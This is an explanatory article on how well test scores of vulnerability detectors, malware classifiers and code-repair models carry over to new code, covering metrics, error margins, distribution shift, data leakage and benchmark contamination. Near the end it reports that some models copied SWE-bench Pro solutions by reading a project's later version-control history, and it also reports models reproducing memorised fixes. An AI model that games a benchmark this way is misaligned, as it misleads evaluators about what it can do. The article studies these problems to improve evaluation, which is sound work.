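# How far the test scores of specialised code and security models generalise

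## What a score on held-out data measures

Specialised code and security models are machine-learning models trained from scratch, or adapted from a larger general-purpose model, for one family of tasks on software. Developers usually report such a model's score on held-out data. These are examples from the same collection as the training data, but kept out of training and used only for testing. The people who deploy the model care about how it performs on other code, such as their own repositories, next year's malware, or the output of whichever compiler they use. Whether the score carries over to that code depends first on what the score estimates.

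The tasks vary widely. A vulnerability detector typically takes one function, a named block of source code, and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) presents a fairly small detector, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to reason about the code before giving a verdict. Malware classifiers work on whole programs or apps. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) separates detection (malicious or not) from family classification, which identifies the known lineage a malicious sample belongs to. Alert triage starts from the output of a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it and may raise thousands of warnings on a large codebase, many of them false. The model picks out the warnings worth an engineer's time. Binary analysis starts from a compiled program. Compilers commonly discard the names of functions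 and variables, and a name-recovery model predicts them, so that an analyst sees `parse_header` instead of a memory address. A repair model takes a buggy function and generates a patch.

Detection, classification and triage are scored by counting right answers. A recovered name often gets partial credit if it resembles the original. A patch usually counts as correct if the patched program passes its tests, so the score depends on the tests as well as the model.

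### Splitting the data

Developers commonly divide a labelled dataset into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set to choose between settings and between saved states of the model (checkpoints), and the test set to get the final score. PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, comes already divided. *Reva* (2026), which presents a vulnerability detector of that name, lists 3,789 training pairs, 480 validation pairs and 435 test pairs. Each pair holds a vulnerable function and a benign version of it. A split is worth having only if the test set isn't used to choose the model. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) followed this rule in its experiments on subsets of PrimeVul, using 607 validation functions to pick each checkpoint and running only that checkpoint on the 526 test functions.

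*Reva* also cross-validates within the training set, with each fifth of the data taking a turn as the test portion, and keeps all functions from one commit (a single recorded change to a codebase) in the same fifth. Functions edited together tend to resemble each other, so splitting them up would let the model train on functions similar to those in the test portion.

An in-distribution test draws its items from the same source and in the same way as the training data, usually through a random split of one dataset. An out-of-distribution test draws them differently in some stated way. For example, the test functions might come from projects absent from the training data, or the malware might postdate the last training sample. The generalisation gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score, though learning theorists often use the phrase for the training score minus the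 test score. An out-of-distribution score applies only to the kind of data tested, so a good result on Linux kernel functions does not establish that a model is robust in general.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Most detection metrics are calculated from four counts. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is one it misses. A false positive (FP) is a benign function that the model flags, and a true negative (TN) is one it does not flag. *VULSOLVER* (2025), which describes a detector that uses a language model to solve constraints on program behaviour, gives enough detail to work out all four. Of its 1,023 test samples, 531 were vulnerable and 492 were benign. The detector flagged all 531 vulnerable samples and 22 of the benign ones.

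| Metric | Formula | On these counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 1,001 / 1,023 = 97.85% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 531 / 553 = 96.02% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 531 / 531 = 100% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 22 / 492 = 4.47% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 97.97% |

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and here about 4.0% of alarms were wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of benign code that the detector flags, here 4.5%. The two percentages are close only because about half of the test samples were vulnerable. Precision falls as flaws become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

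The make-up of the test set affects the other metrics too. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that a model which calls every function vulnerable reaches an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, with perfect recall and a precision of one half, without distinguishing vulnerable functions from safe ones. On *VULSOLVER*'s slightly unbalanced set, the same model would reach 0.68. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore close to worthless on such data, though it might be impressive on data where one function in a hundred is vulnerable. The evaluation subset in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) is an extreme case, because it held only vulnerable functions. There were no benign functions to flag by mistake, so precision was 100% by construction and accuracy equalled recall, as the paper acknowledges.

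Smaller scoring conventions also affect the result. *Reva* counts a function as benign when a detector fails to return a verdict. On balanced pairs, a failed run therefore counts as correct about half the time, if failures are as common on vulnerable functions as on benign ones. The rule is reasonable and applies equally to every method in the comparison, but it still affects the resulting accuracy.

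### From a sample to a population

Let P stand for the distribution that produced the dataset. A random draw from P yields an input X, such as a function, together with its label Y. For a fixed model f, the true error under P is the average loss over all such draws:

R(P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) from P

Here ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so R(P) is the chance of a mistake and accuracy is 1 − R(P). Nobody can observe R(P) directly, because that would take every function that the collection process could ever have produced. A test on n held-out items gives an estimate:

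R̂ = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments and set out when R̂ is a sound measurement of R(P). The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The items must be independent draws from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. They add that nobody can directly test the assumption of independent, identical draws. It serves as a guideline for collecting data, and it limits the estimate to the population that the collection process sampled.

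A user wants the error under some target population Q, say all the functions that a company will write next year:

R(Q) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) from Q

The distance between the error that the user wants and the error that the developer reported splits exactly into two parts:

R(Q) − R̂ = (R(Q) − R(P)) + (R(P) − R̂)

The part R(P) − R̂ is sampling error. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* uses the central limit theorem to show that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many test items. The part R(Q) − R(P) does not depend on n, so adding held-out functions from P makes the estimate of R(P) more precise but gives no information about this difference.

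The gap can be large even when people try hard to keep Q equal to P. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount an example from computer vision. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the field's best-known image benchmark, by following the original collection procedure. Existing models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images. The original test set had roughly 100 images for each of 1,000 classes, enough to keep the sampling margin to a few tenths of a point. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected. If years of tuning against the old test set were the cause, the newest models should have dropped most, but they dropped less.

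### One detector, 1,000 functions

Take a detector that labels 900 of 1,000 held-out functions correctly. How far might its accuracy under P be from 90%?

Hoeffding's inequality, which *AutoSpec* (2024) states in its two-sided form, covers the average of any n independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1:

Pr(|R̂ − R(P)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 1,000, ε is 0.043, so the 95% margin is 4.3 points and the interval runs from 85.7% to 94.3%. The derivation in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) relies on fixing the classifier first, so that its errors on fresh test items are independent draws, as the inequality requires. The bound does not depend on how the detector works internally, but the interval is wide because the bound must also hold for detectors with error rates near one half, where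 scores vary the most.

The normal approximation uses the observed error rate instead of the worst-case one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong score as √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), where s̄ is the average score. For the detector that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.9 points, or an interval from 88.1% to 91.9%. Most published error bars on accuracy use this approximation, but it fails when the score is at or near 0% or 100%. *VULSOLVER*'s detector missed none of 531 vulnerable samples, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. If the samples were independent, an exact calculation would give an upper limit of 0.6% on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

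The n in these formulas also depends on the metric. For recall, it is the number of vulnerable items in the test set. If 500 of the 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a recall of 90% has a margin of 2.6 points, but if only 50 are, the margin is 8.3 points.

Both margins for the detector's accuracy assume 1,000 independent functions. Functions from one project share authors, libraries and habits, and a detector that stumbles on one of them is likelier to stumble on its neighbours. Miller handles such groups, or clusters, by adding up the products of deviations for every pair of items within a group:

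SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄), over all ordered pairs i ≠ j from the same group

Suppose the 1,000 functions come from 50 projects, 20 from each, and the detector's scores on any two functions from the same project have a correlation of 0.2. Each score is then correlated with 19 others, which multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, from 0.00009 to 0.000432. The 1,000 functions give about as much precision as 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208, independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 4.1 points.

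It is a coincidence that 4.1 is so close to Hoeffding's 4.3. Hoeffding's inequality also requires independence, and the independent units in this example are the 50 project averages. With n = 50, the inequality gives a margin of 19 points.

The correlation of 0.2 is made up for the example, and real values vary a lot. Miller computed naive and clustered standard errors for existing language-model tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, which has several questions about each reading passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Anyone with item-level results and project names can do the same calculation for a vulnerability detector. Without it, a reader can't easily tell whether a printed margin of two points should have been four.

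Collecting more functions from the same 50 projects barely narrows the margin. Even with unlimited functions from each, the margin in the example would only fall to 3.7 points, whereas 1,000 functions from 1,000 different projects would bring it back to 1.9. The right margin depends on the claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) shows that clustered errors rest on the assumption that the population of interest contains clusters (here, projects) beyond those in the sample. If the claim concerns only the 50 projects, and the functions are a random sample of their code, the ordinary margin is enough. A claim about other projects needs the clustered margin. It also needs the 50 projects to be roughly a random sample of those other projects, but dataset builders seldom choose projects at random.

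All of this applies to one detector and one test. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that a team which tries many models on one test set and keeps the best will report an error below the true one, sometimes far below, and that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. If 20 detectors were all fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality can still cover the whole group by giving each a twentieth of the allowed 5% chance of failure, which raises the margin on 1,000 functions from 4.3 to 5.8 points. This correction fails once developers use one detector's test score to design the next, because the new detector is then no longer independent of the test data. *Generalization in Classification* calls this adaptive overfitting but adds that worst-case analyses may be too pessimistic about ordinary practice, a view the ImageNet episode tends to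 support.

Suppose the detector's accuracy is 90% under P but 75% on the company's own code. With 1,000 independent test functions, the normal interval is 88.1% to 91.9%. With 100,000, it is 89.8% to 90.2%. Labelling a hundred times as many functions gives the developer a much more precise estimate of accuracy under P, which is still 15 points higher than the accuracy on the company's code.

### How the target population can differ

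The company's code could differ from the dataset in its inputs, in its base rate (the share of functions that are vulnerable), or in the relation between input and label. Each of these differences requires different evidence.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x), the probability that a given input is malicious or vulnerable, stays the same. Barbero and colleagues give the example of Android apps whose calls to system functions become more or less frequent over the years. The same shift occurs when a vulnerability detector is trained on image-parsing libraries and then applied to network drivers. An unchecked copy into a buffer is just as dangerous in a driver, but the surrounding code is of a kind that was rare in the training data. Reweighting the old test results towards the kinds of code that the company writes can help, but only for kinds that the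 old test set contained.

A change in the base rate, or label shift, alters the proportions of malicious and benign inputs but not what the inputs in each class look like. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) creates such a shift with AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps in which malware is far rarer than harmless software, by resampling it to 80% malware to imitate a high-threat environment. This is the easiest kind of shift to handle, because recall and the false-positive rate stay the same and accuracy can be calculated from them and the new proportions. If the 90% detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 15% on a balanced test set, then on code where 1% of functions are vulnerable its accuracy is 0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 85% = 85.1%. No new test is needed, provided that only the proportions have changed.

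Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so that the same input now deserves a different label. Barbero and colleagues describe a new malware family that is indistinguishable from benign apps in the features the classifier uses. For source code, consider a function that copies data without checking its length. The function is harmless in a project where every caller checks the length first, but the identical text is a vulnerability in a project where no caller does. Measuring the error rate on the second project requires labels from that project, no matter how many labelled functions the first provides. The type of shift also depends on what information the model receives. If the detector is given the calling code as well, the two inputs are no longer identical, and the change in the relation becomes a change in the inputs.

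These categories overlap in practice, and papers define them differently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(y|x) can change when the base rate changes, even if the appearance of each class stays the same, so defining concept shift as any change in P(y|x) also covers much of label shift. Barbero and colleagues concede that it can be extremely hard to say how much of a model's error each type of shift caused, and they follow the custom in security research of calling all of it "concept drift". *ADAPT* (2025), on malware detection, also treats concept drift and dataset shift as synonyms. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) restricts covariate shift to cases where the base rate stays constant, and uses "domain shift" where the inputs and the base rate both change. A claim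 that a model is robust to "drift" or "covariate shift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the paper defines the term.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), draws a related distinction between two meanings of "accuracy" for general-purpose language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them.

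If the detector with 900 right answers always gives the same answer to the same function, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, with no margin of error because there is nothing left to estimate. The margin of 1.9 points applies to generalised accuracy, where the 1,000 functions are a sample from a larger population that nobody has seen.

Many language models sample their answers, so they may judge the same function differently on two runs. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which items happened to be in the test and a part that comes from random variation in the answers to each item. Running the model several times per item reduces only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. NIST's *New Report*, the web page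 announcing the publication, explains that the usual formula gives intervals that are valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the only uncertainty comes from random variation in the answers. The page adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully announce that its detector beats a rival on a given test set when the evidence does not establish that it would beat the rival on another set of the same kind.

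Keller and colleagues compared ways of computing these intervals on 22 language models and three public benchmarks. They favour generalised linear mixed models, a form of regression that estimates each item's difficulty and each model's ability. The method separates the two sources of variance and gives tighter intervals, but it requires more assumptions. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with questions about small tables and the other on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more from one question to the next, while the argument task showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate for the table task should therefore write more questions, whereas repeated runs would help more on the argument task.

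Generalised accuracy is accuracy on a wider population of items *similar to those in the benchmark*. In the notation above, it is 1 − R(P), whereas a claim about the company's own code needs 1 − R(Q). If the test items are C functions from open-source projects with published fixes, the interval applies to other C functions of that kind, but not to Java, firmware, or code whose flaws nobody has yet found and fixed. The evaluator must judge what counts as similar from how the items came to be in the benchmark, because a statistical model cannot determine this. The choice between 1.9 and 4.1 points also depends on this judgement, specifically on whether functions from unseen projects count as similar.

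### Construct validity and external validity

AI evaluators have adopted long-standing terms from research on human testing to describe how well a score supports a claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for what people use it to claim, in this case that a model can recognise vulnerable code. External validity is the degree to which a result holds under relevant changes of setting, such as a different project, year or compiler.

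Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a measurement supports an inference only together with certain assumptions, and they call the study of those assumptions construct validity. On their account, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The 90% figure can be a valid basis for "this detector errs on about one in ten functions from this dataset" but an invalid one for "this detector finds nine in ten of the vulnerabilities in our product", which concerns different code and changes the metric from accuracy to recall. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat external validity as one group of conditions within construct validity, and content validity, which concerns whether the items and labels represent the task at all, as another. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) differs mostly in classification, since it lists some kinds of validity separately from construct validity.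 One of these is criterion validity, which means agreement with an already validated standard.

A detector's score can be stable across settings without being evidence that the detector recognises vulnerabilities. Suppose a dataset's builders labelled every function touched by a security fix as vulnerable, and that such functions tend to be long. A detector that had learned only to flag long functions might keep its score from project to project, as long as every project was labelled the same way. Conversely, a detector might recognise unchecked copies in C but be useless on Java.

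Image classifiers scored lower on new image collections than on ImageNet, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which models are better at classifying images in general, but not claims about their error rates. If the same held for security models, a held-out score would be a fair guide to which of two detectors to buy, but would not reliably indicate how many engineers the buyer needs to handle false alarms, since that depends on the error rate on the buyer's own code. However, the evidence for stable rankings comes from photographs, and photographers, unlike malware authors, are not trying to evade the classifier.

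## Test items the model has already seen

The margins of error calculated so far assume that the test items are independent of the model. This assumption fails if information about a test item reaches the model during training, which is called leakage. The model may then answer correctly from memory, so the score no longer estimates its accuracy, even on the dataset's own distribution P. A larger test set does not help, because the additional items leak at the same rate.

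Test items can end up in the training data in several ways. A random split can put one copy of a function in the training set and another in the test set. Two datasets drawn from the same projects can contain the same functions, so a model trained on one and tested on the other may be tested on functions from its training data. The test code and its fix may also be in public repositories used for a language model's pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text and code.

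### Copies within one dataset

Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a function, and the builder randomly assigns 80% of the functions to the training set. If one copy lands in the test set, the other has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. With five copies, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8%.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, the paper that introduced PrimeVul, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) normalised the formatting of the code in four older datasets, then searched the training sets for exact copies of the vulnerable test functions. They found copies of 18.9% of these functions in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. DiverseVul's builders had already removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text, but reformatted copies remained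 because a single extra space changes the hash.

These percentages limit how much exact copies can inflate a score. Let d be the share of vulnerable test functions with a copy in the training set, and r the detector's recall on the rest. If the detector has memorised the correct label for every copy, its measured recall is d + (1 − d)r. With the CVEfixes figure for d and a true recall r of 50%, measured recall is 59.5%, which is 9.5 points too high.

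Near-duplicates can also leak, and are harder to count. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) also treats two functions as duplicates if they differ by a few added, removed or altered statements. It traces many such copies to successive versions of the same code. In D2A, one of the datasets it covers, a random sample of 30 groups of duplicates contained 2,288 functions, or about 76 per group. A random split would almost certainly divide a group that large. The study counted only duplicates with the same label. A typical security fix changes just a few lines, so without this rule, vulnerable functions would have been grouped with their own patched versions.

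One vulnerability can also span several functions, and a random split may put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* (2024) retrained detectors with all the parts of each vulnerability kept in the same set, which was expected to lower their scores. ReVeal did get worse on most metrics. LineVul mostly found more of the vulnerabilities but lost precision. However, LineVul's new training set also contained more vulnerable functions than the old one, so removing the leak was not the only change.

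### Which duplicates inflate a score

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, counted duplicates in seven public datasets. They started with 304,726 pairs, each meant to contain a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Ignoring whitespace, they removed repeated pairs, then pairs whose two functions were identical, and finally conflicts, in which the vulnerable function in one pair matched the fixed function in another. Each percentage below is a share of the pairs that remained at that step.

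| Dataset | Pairs at the start | Repeated pairs | Identical sides | Conflicts | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 188,635 | 161 (0.1%) | 177,842 (94.4%) | 351 (3.3%) | 10,281 |
| CleanVul | 42,063 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42,063 |
| CVEfixes | 41,829 | 22,582 (54.0%) | 1,518 (7.9%) | 494 (2.8%) | 17,235 |
| DiverseVul | 14,484 | 8 (0.1%) | 502 (3.5%) | 10 (0.1%) | 13,964 |
| PrimeVul | 4,704 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,704 |
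| SafeCoder | 1,268 | 16 (1.3%) | 13 (1.0%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1,238 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 11,743 | 0 | 366 (3.1%) | 117 (1.0%) | 11,260 |
| All seven | 304,726 | 22,767 (7.5%) | 180,241 (63.9%) | 973 (1.0%) | 100,745 |

Two thirds of the pairs disappeared, but most of them could not have inflated a score. Repeated pairs can, because both copies carry the same labels and a detector that memorises one gets the other right. Almost all of them are in CVEfixes. (If 54% of its pairs are repeats, a random split should leak far more than the 18.9% that Ding and colleagues measured, so the two teams probably worked from different extracts of the dataset.)

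Pairs with identical sides have the opposite effect. If one side is labelled "vulnerable" and the other "fixed", a detector that gives the same answer to the same text gets exactly one right. If one side is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a detector that memorises the first gets the second wrong. These pairs therefore add label noise and pull accuracy towards 50%, as do the conflicts.

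BigVul's 94% probably results more from how the dataset is labelled than from contradictory labels. BigVul follows the usual method, as described by Ding and colleagues. If a security fix changed a function, the earlier version is labelled vulnerable, and functions that the fix left alone are labelled non-vulnerable. Most of the 177,842 pairs are probably untouched functions, which are identical before and after the fix. They seem contradictory only if they are read as vulnerable code paired with its fix. However, some contradictions are real, because Ding and colleagues also found identical BigVul functions with opposite labels.

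### Overlap between datasets

Li and colleagues also measured how much the datasets overlap. The largest overlap is between PrimeVul and DiverseVul, with 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also occurring in DiverseVul. These roughly 3,300 shared vulnerabilities make up about 24% of DiverseVul, because it is about three times as large as PrimeVul.

This overlap matters when a developer trains a model on DiverseVul and presents PrimeVul as an independent test, because the model may have already seen 70% of the vulnerable test functions. It does not affect a model trained and tested on PrimeVul alone. VulnPatchPairs shares less than 1% of its items with any of the other six, so it would leak far less. Li and colleagues removed every overlap before testing models on their own benchmark, BenchVul.

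### How much leakage adds

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, examined how often leakage affects security research on language models. They looked for nine common pitfalls in all 72 papers from this field that leading security and software-engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two of the fifteen reviewers read each paper independently and then resolved any disagreements.

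Leakage affected or probably affected 47 of the papers (65%). It was confirmed in 20 papers (28%), throughout 15 of them and in part of the other 5. The reviewers judged it likely in the other 27, without direct evidence, for instance because the test data had been online before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Only 10 of the 47 papers discussed the problem.

The team then leaked test data on purpose. They split Devign (which CodeXGLUE reuses), DiverseVul and PrimeVul into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, and fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on each. They also trained five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they added more. The formula for copies predicts roughly this pattern, since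 the model has memorised each leaked item that it might otherwise get wrong.

This leakage was severe, because the models saw the test functions with their labels over ten passes through the data. But even direct training on test items does not guarantee right answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire mathematics and science benchmarks. The resulting model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% for one trained on 1.2 million clean examples. A contaminated score can therefore be well above what the model would otherwise have achieved without looking unusually high.

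### What a failure to recite rules out

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders look for signs that a model has memorised test items. Evertz and colleagues tested seven models for this on PrimeVul, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave each model the project name, the commit's identifier and the first half of the commit message, and asked for the rest. They did the same with the first halves of functions. In 100 attempts of each kind, no model produced a match, even when the team counted texts that shared 75% of their words as matches. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 commit messages, in case safety training was stopping it from reproducing memorised text, made no difference.

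For each model, zero matches in 100 random attempts means that this prompt could extract less than about 3% of PrimeVul functions, at 95% confidence. That rules out widespread verbatim recall under these conditions. Evertz and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, calling the result strong evidence that leakage is unlikely, partly because they found no trace of PrimeVul's repositories in the web crawls listed in the GPT-3 paper. But that paper dates from 2020, and newer models also train on code collected from sources other than web crawls.

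Experiments on models with public training data show how much a recall test can miss. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) asked such models to complete snippets from repositories. The test identified every repository in the training data when it used snippets that recurred within a repository, but only 43% when the team dropped that requirement. Four standard detection methods, which use the probabilities a model assigns to each word, did little better than chance at identifying whether a particular bug fix had been in the training data. A model can also remember the idea of a fix but write it differently, or remember that a function once had a vulnerability without being able to recite the function. The latter is enough to raise a vulnerability detector's score.

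### SWE-bench and its successors

The evidence of contamination is much stronger for code repair. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 reported issues, mostly bugs, from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems engineers had checked, and it became the standard test for coding models. The issues, fixes and tests are all public. Wu and colleagues examined six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and found about 70% of their fixes in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code.

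Comparing models' scores on older and newer SWE-bench issues no longer shows whether having seen the issues in training raises scores. Most of the fixes date from before 2023 and most leading models have training cutoffs in 2024 or later, so these models could have seen both the old and new issues. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) repeats the original SWE-bench paper's argument that older issues were no easier for models than newer ones.

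In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, the best models were right a little over half the time. Accuracy was also lower on newer issues from the original 12 projects, so familiarity with the projects cannot fully explain the high scores. In another test, the models saw only the code just above each fix, and wrote at least one block of the fix word for word in 11.7% to 31.6% of the problems, depending on the model. But some fixes change a single line, and a good model could guess a few of those without having seen them.

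OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest examples for hints that gave too much away. It published examples but no overall rate. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to add a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the issue text did not. Its written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

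These findings establish exposure, but not how much it raises scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Across four models the drop ranged from 6.0 to 14.4 points, and the largest was on a subset chosen for strong signs of leakage. In the three models where the team tested each change separately, renaming lowered scores the most.

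The disguise might simply have made the problems harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 problems that postdate GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 (17.27%) with or without it. If the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15, so the check is useful but rests on a difference of about five problems. The score on renamed problems is probably the better guide for a company with private code, since no model has memorised the names in its repositories.

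Wu and colleagues discarded every problem whose fix was probably in the model's training data. GPT-4's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative drop of 42.5%. For Doubao-Seed, a 2025 model, it fell only from 78.8% to 74.7%. They conclude that newer models generalise better, but the remaining problems are not a random sample. They kept a problem if its fix was no longer recognisable in the project's code at the training cutoff, and code that developers later rewrote may be harder to repair. They also report relative drops of at least 20% for the top ten systems on problems that would take an engineer one to four hours, but that comparison uses at most 25 remaining problems per system.

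OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model that reproduced a complete fix. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because of the quality of the tasks rather than contamination. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, for instance because the tests required details that the instructions left out.

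SWE-bench Pro also had a leak that did not involve training. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the public test environments could retain a project's later history, including the fix, which a model could read with ordinary version-control commands. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions this way. Deleting the later history before the test closes this leak but does not change what the model learned in training.

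### What the remedies miss

Removing duplicates before splitting takes little effort, and every dataset builder should do it. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of vulnerability detection, recommends combining it with a fixed split by date. Comparing text without whitespace still misses a copy with one renamed variable, and looser matching risks treating vulnerable code and its fix as duplicates. Keeping each project entirely on one side of the split catches most copies within a project. In *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of Java vulnerabilities, splitting by project lowered the F1 of the detector UniXcoder from 0.446 to 0.298. Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because unfamiliar projects are also harder. None of these steps affects what was in a model's pre-training data.

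Test data from after the training cutoff address contamination from pre-training, and Evertz and colleagues recommend them as the first choice. But new repositories can contain old code. Wu and colleagues selected repositories created after a cutoff as examples that the models could not have seen, but their test sometimes flagged them as familiar. Code reused from older projects caused 90% of these false alarms. For models whose developers do not publish a cutoff, Wu and colleagues had to assume one three months before release. New problems are also scarce at first, and they are no longer unseen once the next model trains on them.

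Developers can also screen a public benchmark for problems that a model seems to have memorised. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded the flagged problems from its headline scores on several versions of SWE-bench. Any memorised problems that the screen missed would still count towards those scores. *SWE Atlas* also compares models' patches with the original patches and finds little similarity, but says this does not prove that the models had memorised nothing.

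Private tests offer the most protection if their problems are new as well as hidden. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model during the evaluation, but anyone can download them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a possible result. When the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro was asked to list its instructions for a music-harmony task, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, though the instructions mentioned none of them. OpenAI favours problems that experts write privately from scratch, but these are expensive. Outsiders also cannot inspect a private test for wrong labels or broken tasks, and secrecy does not prevent adaptive overfitting if developers keep reusing the test.

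## Wrong labels, missing context and shortcuts

Even if a dataset has no duplicates and the model has never seen the test items, a high score shows only that the model can predict the dataset's labels, not that it can recognise vulnerable code. Some labels are wrong, and a single function often doesn't contain enough information to determine the right label. Labels also tend to correlate with features unrelated to security, and a model can score well by learning those.

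### Labels taken from security patches

The usual labelling method treats every function that a security fix changed as having been vulnerable, but developers often edit harmless functions in the same commit. For example, if they fix a buffer overflow by passing the buffer's size to a function as an extra argument, they also have to edit every function that calls it, and all those callers get labelled "vulnerable".

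*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* estimates that 20% of the "vulnerable" labels in Devign, 45.7% in BigVul and 71% in D2A are wrong. All three datasets are built from real projects, but D2A's labels come from static-analyser warnings that disappeared after a bug fix, not from security patches. The researchers read samples of functions labelled vulnerable and accepted a label if the function was relevant to the vulnerability report or tool warning behind it. They did not check whether the flaws could be exploited or review functions labelled benign.

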